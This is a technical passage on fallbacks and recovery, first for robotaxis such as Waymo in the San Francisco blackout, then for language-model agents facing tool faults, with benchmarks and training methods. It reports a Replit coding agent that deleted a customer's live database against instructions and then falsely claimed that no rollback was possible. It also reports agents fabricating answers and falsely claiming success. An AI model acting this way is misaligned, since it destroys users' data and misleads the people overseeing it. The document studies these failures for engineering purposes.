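During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data cited by city officials (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). Some of these stops may have been ordinary traffic jams. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) lists at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

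Waymo does not say whether the rule that triggers a request is learned or hand-written. The cars crossed thousands of dark signals, so the case is little evidence of weak driving skill. It suggests that the people supporting the cars had limited capacity, but the evidence for that comes mainly from Waymo. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a company representative cited trade secrets and declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, or when. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, later used stoppage data that Waymo shared, but said that the city's own records could not fully show how the cars affected emergency services.

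Other causes may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A car without a connection cannot get help. Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may have rejected their helpers' suggestions, or that the company managed its queue badly. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order of arrival would waste time on cars that could not move until another car did.

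Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, this raises the threshold for asking remote staff for help, which frees staff but removes a check at junctions where other drivers may be confused. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University says the episode shows the need to regulate remote assistance.

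### Why a stop is not always safe

Cars stopped in dangerous places again in 2026. Police in the Chinese city of Wuhan said a "system malfunction" had halted more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. No injuries were reported. The police did not explain in their statement whether the cars could no longer drive or a safety routine stopped them, so the case shows only that one cause can stop a large part of a fleet.

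On 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and road closures after San Francisco's fireworks trapped about a dozen Waymo cars. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that some waited so long that their batteries ran out and they could no longer drive away, and tow trucks had to remove several.

A car that stops in traffic depends on other drivers to avoid it. In its analysis of the Cruise crash, Exponent gives 2 to 3 seconds as a typical reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night. At 50 miles per hour, a driver covers 45 to 67 metres in that time before starting to brake.

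A fallback ends in what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", though the risk need not be minimal. Koopman notes that the standard behind the term, SAE J3016, requires only a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum. He says a car that waits for help in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, the class of systems that rely on a person to take over. Robotaxi companies claim level 4, in which the car handles its own fallback.

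A car has to do more driving to reach a better stopping place. To get to the kerb, it has to find a gap, follow its map and detect what is around and beneath it, the abilities that failed in the Cruise crash. A two-legged robot can't stop in mid-step without falling. Engineers who choose stopping as a fallback because it is simple should therefore check that it is still simple when the machine can't safely stop where it is.

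### Fallback or retraining

Retraining and fallbacks have different costs:

| Response | Cost to build | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the main policy | Corrections or simulated practice, then new tests | Possible loss of ordinary skill |
| Simple verified controller | A model of the system and a proof | Unnecessary takeovers |
| Learned recovery policy | Examples of failures, then its own tests | Errors in unfamiliar failures |
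| Stop | Low, unless the place matters | Blocked roads and stranded passengers |
| Person | Staff and reliable connections | Delays, and queues when many cars need help |

Retraining makes the most sense for failures that engineers know about, that happen often enough to provide data, and that the system can recover from. It removes the need for a takeover in those cases but doesn't help with undiscovered failures. A fallback can help with those if its detector detects them. A simple rule can also take less work than more training if engineers can state the limit in numbers, as with the front-collision rule in *Lao Siji*.

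Retraining the policy changes the network's features and its usual scores, so engineers have to recalibrate the detector. They also have to check that the fallback can handle the states in which the new policy hands over control.

A fallback can have a high overall success rate even if it often fails in real emergencies. In the earlier example, 999 of 1,089 takeovers happen when nothing is wrong. If the fallback succeeds in 99.9% of those and in 60% of the 90 real emergencies, its overall success rate is about 97%. To show that it succeeds in more than 99% of real emergencies, we would need to observe 299 of them without a failure, which would take about 330,000 episodes.

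Engineers can test a fallback as they would a policy, by starting it in off-nominal states. The trials should include wrong inputs, such as sensor data that places a pedestrian beside the car when she is under it. If the fallback is a person, the trials should also include an hour when most of the fleet requests help at once and part of the network is down.

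## Testing how language-model agents respond to failures

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, for example to query a database, search the web or send an email. The software around the model, often called the harness, runs each call and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next call. The model is the policy, and each call is an action. Agents reach off-nominal states too, because services time out, files disappear and databases return wrong records.

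### What carries over from robots

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, as a car's do. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer but looks up the wrong order. It refunds that order, receives a confirmation and reports success. Nothing it observes after the lookup reveals the mistake, so errors can compound unnoticed.

Tests of agents also consist largely of runs without failures. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, point out that current benchmarks assume that tools respond correctly and on time. Scores from these benchmarks therefore provide almost no information about how often an agent recovers once a failure has occurred.

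Recovery should be easier for language-model agents than for robots. Their actions are discrete, so they have no equivalent of a small steering error that gradually grows, although one wrong character in a file name can still select the wrong file. Their training data includes many manuals, forum posts and server logs that describe errors such as timeouts and how people fixed them, whereas a cloned driving policy is trained on hardly any examples of skids. Tools also often return error messages, which sometimes include the remedy, such as trying again in five seconds.

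These advantages shrink when a failure is silent, meaning that it returns a plausible but wrong result with no error message. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent queries containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven answered at least one of these queries without reporting an error. Some ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which inflated the count by up to 691 times.

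### The test procedure

A recovery test for an agent uses fault injection:

1. Choose a task in an environment that can be reset, with a known sequence of calls that completes it.
2. Run the agent at least twice without a fault and save the final state of the environment each time.
3. Put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. It passes calls through unchanged until a set step and then injects one fault.
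4. Record separately whether the agent notices the fault, replans, recovers and repeats itself.
5. Compare the results with the fault-free runs.

An agent notices a fault if it treats the faulty result as a problem in what it writes next. It replans if its next call uses a different tool or different arguments from the failed one. It recovers if the environment ends in the same state as in a fault-free run, and it repeats itself if it calls the same tool three or more times in a row. A single success score would not distinguish an agent that missed the fault from one that noticed it but found no way around it, although the two need different remedies.

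The fault-free runs are necessary because agents sometimes report problems when nothing is wrong. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can finish the same task differently on two fault-free runs.

### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) applied this procedure to 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard benchmark. The tasks include managing files, trading shares, booking travel and controlling a vehicle. Three of the four faults produce an explicit error: a timeout, a tool that is no longer available, and a renamed parameter that makes the tool reject the call. The fourth lets the call succeed but alters the returned value, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

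The six models were three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it acts, and a related model that doesn't. The pairs came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. None of the models was among the strongest of late 2026, and DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025. Each model ran every task twice with each of the four faults and twice without a fault. A second round for the Claude pair brought the total to 1,920 trials. Two of the faults could occur only if the agent called a particular tool, so Kraishan excluded trials in which the intended fault didn't occur and analysed the remaining 1,694.

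A separate language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether there had been a fault. Its judgments matched Kraishan's coding in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a clean run | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not defined | 0 |
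| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Overall, agents treated explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values in 58.8%. The 58.8% figure probably overstates how often they detected the wrong value, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. If they raise false alarms at the same rate whether or not there is a fault, they detected about 44% of the wrong values, because 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.268 is about 0.59. The same correction lowers the figure for explicit errors only to about 88%.

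Two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of 59.6% after a timeout is just slightly below the baseline. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. Kraishan's explanation is that no retry can bring the tool back.

The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values can include trials in which the agent gave the user false information, because recovery depends only on the state of the environment. If an agent reads a wrong share price and passes it on to the user, the environment is the same as in a clean run, so the trial counts as a recovery.

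Across three pairs of models, the reasoning model noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than its sibling but changed its next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery was about the same. The difference in noticing is clearest for Qwen3, and three pairs are too few for a general claim about reasoning models. Noticing a fault was only weakly associated with recovering from it once Kraishan controlled for the type of fault and the model. Adding a line to the prompt telling the Claude pair to check every result made no measurable difference.

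Most of the repeated calls were retries with changed arguments. Agents repeated a call exactly in under 2% of the trials with a fault, so endless loops were rare, although the limit of 15 calls per trial would also have cut them short. An agent that detected a fault but wrote nothing about it would count as having missed it.

### Wrong answers presented as fact

Kraishan's measure of recovery leaves out what the agent tells the user, which Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each designed with a way around the fault. A language model compared each final answer with the known correct one and classified it as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result), or a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value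 as fact).

| Final answer | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.6% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Honest failure | 26.9% | 18.1% | 48.4% | 55.2% |
| Fabrication | 5.5% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 25.9% |

These rates come from 2,100 runs with a fault and include any mistakes the agents would have made without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so ranking the agents by correct answers alone would hide this difference.

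The type of fault affected how runs ended more than the model did. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750.

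"Fabrication" is a harsh word for that case, because the agent correctly added up the rows it received. Its mistake was failing to check whether any were missing. The label covers both invented values and correct calculations on incomplete data, which probably need different remedies.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the returned content causes fabrication by changing only the tool's response and keeping the task, the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between fault types, because those faults occurred in different tasks and tools.

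When a persistent fault was visible, agents that repeated the failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that repeated it three or more times, so long series of retries don't seem to cause fabrication. The agents that retried three or more times mostly gave up and said so, and only 10.9% of their runs ended in a correct answer.

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This result and Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less could both be true despite the apparent conflict, because Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from the same agents, while Kraishan compared models that had been trained differently.

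### Faults in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface to the servers that provide them. Iannillo and colleagues placed a fault injector on this connection. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects. About 71% of the resulting faults were explicit errors and 19% were wrong or malformed data. The rest were delays and calls that never returned. About 91% of all the faults were permanent, recurring on every later call.

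The experiment covered two open-weight OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The fault injector was absent in the first condition, passed everything through unchanged in the second, and injected faults in the third. A language model scored the results from 0 to 10.

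Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23. The larger model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and slightly fewer of its runs finished without a timeout or crash (91.1% compared with 95.6%). Size may still have a modest benefit, since the uncertainty is wide and both models belong to one family. Results differed more between frameworks than between models, but Iannillo and colleagues treat that evidence as only suggestive.

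The fall in the score reflects impossible tasks as well as poor recovery. Each task used a single server, and most faults were permanent, so in some runs no agent could have obtained the data. These runs should be counted separately.

Some answers also scored well without any recovery. In one run under the fault condition, an agent converted units from memory without using its tools and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its choice of tools. When Iannillo and colleagues gave credit only for answers that rested on tool results, the fulfilment score fell by 63% instead of 58%.

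### Separating the kinds of recovery

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark that separates recoverable faults from unrecoverable ones. Its 400 tasks are built from 270 simulated tools, and the designers listed every valid route through each task in advance. They ran each task without a fault and with four types of fault, which were either explicit or silent and either temporary or permanent.

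The recovery rate is conditional because it counts only runs in which the agent encountered the fault. An agent counts as recovering if it retries after a temporary fault, takes another route, or stops safely and reports the problem. Stopping counts only when no other route exists.

The nine models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, they recovered on average from 81.4% of temporary explicit errors but only about 28% of temporary silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38.1% for explicit errors and about 18% for silent ones. Many of the silent faults were visible in the tool's response, such as a missing field or contradictory values, so the agents could have found them without further calls.

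Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the clean tasks, 49.0% of those with a temporary explicit error and 5.75% of those with a temporary silent error. With the warning, it completed 75.5% of the tasks with explicit errors and 27.75% of those with silent errors. A benchmark that always warns its agents will therefore overestimate how well they handle errors in deployments without a warning.

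Across the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 17.9 percentage points in success on clean tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. This fits the MCP result, although the models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) tested older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on simpler faults in 1,280 episodes of scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Agents that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Agents that also wrote reflections on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. These counts include only explicit errors, so they don't show how the agents handled partial data.

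The best-known figure from ReliabilityBench, a drop in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from tool faults. Gupta found that success was lowest under limits on the number of requests, at 93.75%, compared with 98.75% for timeouts. Each rate comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four runs.

### Where the measures differ

Wherever researchers have compared explicit errors with plausible wrong data, agents did worse on the wrong data. The size of the gap depends on what they measured:

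| Study | What the figures count | Explicit error | Plausible wrong or partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treated the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, temporary faults | Agent recovered | 81.4% | 28% |
| Zhu and colleagues, permanent faults | Agent recovered | 38.1% | 18% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent stated a wrong answer as fact | 15.3% (file access denied) | 38.3% (partial data) |

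Each study defines recovery differently. Kraishan compares final states, Zhu and colleagues check the agent's response to the fault, and Kaynar and colleagues grade the answer. An agent that passes on a wrong value could count as recovering by Kraishan's measure and as fabricating by theirs. Engineers who quote an agent's recovery rate should state which measure they used.

### Results on newer models

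Newer models handle simple explicit faults well. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested agents that had to read files, create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects, while tools failed. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case in which recovery was possible, while the much older GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 72 of 96 runs. The prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, which made the tasks easier.

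Newer models still often fail when faults are silent. Dip and colleagues asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records matched two or three conditions, while the catalogue ignored a filter or misread a condition. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave a wrong number in 70.2% of these runs, and seven open-weight models averaged 74.0%. Company policy prevented the release of the OpenAI models' logs, so outsiders can't check how those agents went wrong.

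This test is harder than Kraishan's because the response is only a number, with nothing suspicious about it. The agent can still detect the fault by making more queries. Suppose the catalogue has 90 liver samples, 40 from women, and ignores the filter for sex. It then reports 90 liver samples from women and 90 that are not from women, although there are only 90 in total.

Agents often fail to act on evidence that a result is wrong. When the harness ran such a check and warned the open-weight models that a count had failed it, they still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of runs. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol faced different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how much worse a single model does on silent faults than on explicit ones. But the results suggest that near-perfect recovery from explicit errors is no evidence that an agent will detect a wrong result.

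### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin described the events on X as they happened. He had been building an application with the agent for more than a week and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

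Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had received empty query results, panicked, and run a database command without asking. It also told him that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

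By this account, the agent got an unexpected empty result, and its response to that result caused the harm. The agent's false statement about the rollback could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. Because a backup existed, a person could still undo the deletion, which kept the recoverability cost u far below the value of the whole database.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it ran the command, because it wrote the explanation afterwards in reply to an angry user. The word "panicked" may only reflect how people describe similar mistakes. The customer and the company agree that the deletion happened, but neither published a full log, and their accounts don't show whether the database was already empty or the query was faulty.

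The tests described above would probably have missed this failure. Kaynar and colleagues included empty results in one experiment, but they graded only the final answer, so an agent that deleted a table and then reported that the data was unavailable would have counted as an honest failure.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests inject one fault, or one type of fault, per run. ToolMaze leaves out cascades, in which one silent error causes others. The MCP runs averaged about four faults each, but Iannillo and colleagues did not examine how different faults interact. *AgentFaultBench* includes at least one combination of faults, in which the confirmation of a write is lost and a later read returns out-of-date data.

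Several faults are likely in long tasks. If each call has a 2% chance of a fault, the chance of two or more faults is less than 2% in a task of 10 calls but about 91% in a task of 200. Few tests come near that length. In Kraishan's tests, faults occurred at a median of step 3, and the longest planned route in ToolMaze has 15 calls. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), nearly all agent benchmarks use only short tasks that a person might complete in minutes. A fault late in a long task may be harder to handle, because the agent has more earlier results to keep track of and more finished work to lose.

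Irreversible actions are the most serious omission. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation is lost, a retry may pay twice, and giving up may leave the bill unpaid. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested how the software around the model handles this problem. After a crash and a replay, three simple versions of that software each repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while a version with safeguards never did. The experiment replayed recorded model responses, so it doesn't show whether a model would have checked for the first payment before trying again.

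Engineers can test these cases by saving the environment and the conversation partway through long runs and starting trials from there, just as they would test a driving policy by starting the car off course. To test irreversible actions, they need a copy of the system in which payments and deletions do no harm, and a log of every action the agent takes. They should count a duplicate payment or a deleted table as a failure even if the agent's final answer is correct. They can calculate the number of trials the same way as for a driving policy.

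## Training and equipping language-model agents to recover

Engineers can improve an agent's recovery by training its model or by changing the harness. Training can improve judgement that is hard to write down as a rule, such as noticing that a count looks too high. But training requires many examples and access to the model's weights, and engineers have to repeat it for each new model. Changing the harness works with any model, including one available only as an online service, but it helps only with failures that the harness can detect.

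### Training on errors and their repairs

The most direct kind of training shows the model failures together with good responses to them. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, started from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks. They injected errors such as timeouts and malformed results, cut each run at its first error and had GPT-5 write the rest, including the repair. Of the roughly 50,000 runs, 80% contained failures and 20% were clean, so that the model kept its ordinary skill. Each repair starts with a "Recovery:" tag, and the tokens after the tag count extra in training:

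loss = loss(successful runs) + λ · loss(tokens after the tag)

The abstract reports a rise in the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%, but the results table gives 89.68%, so the abstract probably transposes two digits. The 23.75% is the rate for Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model, without any of this training. After training only on ToolBench's successful runs, the same model recovered from 32.76% of failures, which is the fairer baseline for the effect of the repairs.

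Training accounts for only part of the gain. When a call fails, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and carries out the recovery listed for it. Without this lookup, Gemma's recovery rate fell to 61.4%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 79.8% to 48.6%, about the same as the 49.2% it reached after training on successful runs alone. The lookup therefore seems to explain nearly all of Llama's improvement over training on successful runs.

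The test faults also closely resemble the training faults, because both come from the same seven classes of error and the same simulator. GPT-5 wrote the repairs, simulated the tools and graded the results, so a model may score well partly because it repairs errors the way GPT-5 does. Vuddanti and colleagues report another test on errors outside the stored list. For all four models, its recovery rates match those in the main table to the nearest tenth of a point, so it is unclear whether they come from a separate measurement.

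False claims of success also fell, from 71% of failures with untrained Gemma to 17% with PALADIN's version. Training on injected failures without written repairs worked worse, because the agents learned to retry once and often did not switch tools when they should have.

### Learning from the model's own errors

An injected timeout may not resemble the errors a model makes itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the difference matters. Its method, SCoRe, rewards a model for improving its own first answer to a problem. On mathematics problems, the base model's second attempt fixed 9.5% of its wrong answers but spoiled a right answer in 15.8% of cases. After SCoRe training, the figures were 14.5% and 1.4%. A model trained on ready-made pairs of wrong and corrected answers was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing programs it was given,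 but worse than the base model at correcting itself.

Later work applies the same lesson to tools. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models eventually succeed after at least one failed call. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than half the time, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, around 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of errors soon becomes outdated, because the model makes different errors as it improves.

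They build on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and gives each one an advantage of

(R − μ) / σ,

where R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from them.

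Fission-GRPO uses such a failure as a new starting point, adding an error message to the failed call and sampling several attempts from there. If two of eight now succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the successes have an advantage of 1.73 and the failures −0.58. Training therefore favours whatever the two successful attempts did after the error. This is like starting a robot on the floor. Fission-GRPO uses the newest failures first, so that the model practises on errors like those it currently makes.

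The method raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. These gains close only a small part of the gap to Claude Sonnet 4. A second model, which has access to the correct call but must not reveal it, writes many of the error messages. Human checkers found that 96% of the messages followed this rule. Because every practice run contains an error message, the method gives no direct practice with silent failures.

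*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies a related method to the model's reasoning steps. It starts from a series of correct steps followed by a wrong one. Training then raises the probability of a step that corrects the error, relative to the step the model would have written if it had continued without correcting it.

Reinforcement learning can improve recovery without making mistakes rarer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training. They forced a wrong action and let both versions continue from the same state. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, the trained version succeeded in 51.3% of these runs and the original in 38.6%. In a programming test, the rates were 38.5% and 22.9%.

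In ordinary states, however, the trained version chose the better action only 42.8% of the time in the game and 46.8% of the time in the programming test. Its advantage shrank when the agent had few turns, and reversed on some tasks, probably because there was no time left to repair mistakes. Choosing worse single actions is acceptable where u, the loss from a mistake that an expert then repairs, is small, but it is dangerous for payments and deletions, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues warn. When they varied the number of turns allowed during training, performance improved under tight limits and the quality of single actions declined less.

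### On-policy distillation as the counterpart of DAgger

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a usually stronger teacher. Ordinarily, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, so it has the same problem as a cloned driving policy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the student trains on the teacher's sequences but must continue its own, possibly flawed sequences when used. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to watching a chess grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach.

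On-policy distillation has the teacher grade the student's own output instead, in the following loop:

1. The student answers a prompt, including any tool calls, and receives the results of those calls.
2. At each token, the teacher reads the same text and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student towards the teacher.
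4. The student writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out the usual measure of the difference at one token:

Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) and q(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token v, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. Suppose a payment tool has timed out. The student gives 0.7 to "retry" and 0.3 to "check", while the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9. The difference is 0.7 · ln 7 + 0.3 · ln(1/3), or about 1.03. If the student moves to 0.2 and 0.8, it falls to about 0.04.

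As in DAgger, the student's mistakes determine which states receive labels. DAgger's expert names one action per state, whereas the teacher here gives a probability for each token, and fatigue doesn't limit how much it can label. DAgger also keeps all its old data, while this method keeps generating new output. To save computation, the teacher often scores only the tokens that the student rates most likely, so training may not reinforce a repair that the student rates very unlikely.

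The method has spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues list public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 that describe this kind of training or a close variant. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B taught Qwen3-8B. A personal blog post, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), puts the lab's efficiency gain over reinforcement learning at 50 to 100 times, but calls the usual token-by-token estimate surprisingly brittle over long tasks. These figures describe training efficiency and do not show how much better a student recovers when its tools fail.

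Even a strong teacher's actions may not help the student finish a task. According to *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026), one common version of the method trains the student towards those actions without checking whether they help. For example, a teacher might rebuild a damaged index with a long series of commands that the student can start but not complete. The paper therefore weights each action by its effect on the student's expected reward. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the teacher may favour bad behaviour, and that training may erase a correct approach the teacher would not have used. It applies the teacher's signal only where that signal agrees with a check of the result.

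The teacher may also know things that the student cannot know. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) uses a copy of the student as the teacher and gives the copy extra guidance about the task. If the teacher is told that a search tool drops half of its results, it will distrust the results, but the student has no evidence for doing so. The same problem arises when a human driver can see the road but the car's camera cannot. The guidance is safer if it covers only what the student could have found out with another tool call.

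### Retries and targeted repairs in the harness

A harness can often fix a temporary failure before it reaches the model. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) built a tool that records a normal run, replays it with one tool response changed, and then repeats the same fault with a fix switched on. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 105, and the weakest, based on Llama-3.3-70B, passed 77.

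They then made the harness repeat failed calls automatically for the weakest agent. The table shows how many of the ten scenarios it passed:

| Fault | No fix | Automatic retry |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 |
| Out-of-date data | 4 | 3 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result without an error | 1 | 2 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Of the 10 scenarios with an answer to a different question, the same agent passed 3 here but only 1 in another set of runs without a fix. The gains on timeouts and denied permissions are too large to be noise, but they depend on faults that disappear on the second call. A real refusal of access usually persists, and about 91% of the faults that Iannillo and colleagues classified were permanent.

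None of the fixes helped with out-of-date data, where the agent passed 3 or 4 scenarios throughout. Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps, comparing the results of different calls, and testing whether a result answers the question. Engineers have to write such checks for each tool because the checks depend on what a correct answer looks like. A successful fix in AgentCheck covers only the injected fault. The recording run makes real calls, so destructive tools need a sandbox.

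Repeating a call is only one possible repair. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, describe a harness that classifies each failure and chooses a repair to match. It retries a timeout after a delay, corrects malformed arguments, fetches new data when the old data is stale, and consults another source when two disagree. It then verifies the result, and stops or asks for help when its budget runs out. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, they gave three approaches the same number of recovery attempts:

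| Approach | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted repair | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Plan again from the start | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Targeted repair helps most when there is time for only one attempt. With five attempts, simple retries do almost as well, partly because the benchmark samples new faults for each attempt. A second call can therefore succeed even if the first returned stale data, which would rarely happen if the fault were permanent.

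That benchmark did not use a language model. When Babu and Agrawal let a live model choose the tools and write the answers, all three approaches completed every one of their 30 runs, so the test could not show whether one was better. The evidence for verification also comes mainly from the simulated tasks, where a verifier removed all undetected wrong answers, which made up 13.2% to 17.6% of results without one. With the live model, it raised success from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run in 30.

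### How the error reaches the model

If the harness cannot repair a failure, it has to pass the error to the model. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether recovery depends on where the error appears in the conversation. They used temporary errors, where the model should repeat the call; errors that name a value to correct; and errors that no call can fix, where the model should stop and tell the user.

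After a temporary error, five of six models retried the call at most 37% of the time when the error appeared in the tool's response, as it normally does. The same five almost always acted correctly when the harness deleted the failed call and described the failure in the user's message instead. Adding one sentence of advice, such as a note that a retry should work, also helped most models.

Deleting the failed call made Llama models keep calling tools when they should have stopped. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unfixable errors in the normal format but only 2% with the failed call removed. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, even an instruction not to call any more tools had no effect in 60 trials. Keeping the failed call and putting the same note in a new user message after it raised the 70B model's stopping rate to 100%. For the other models, the two formats performed about equally on average,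 so the main reason to prefer the user-message format is that it avoids this failure.

Keeping the failed call may also help later in the task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. An agent may reuse the earlier repair if it is still in the conversation. Some types of error may also be easier to recover from, which would produce the same pattern.

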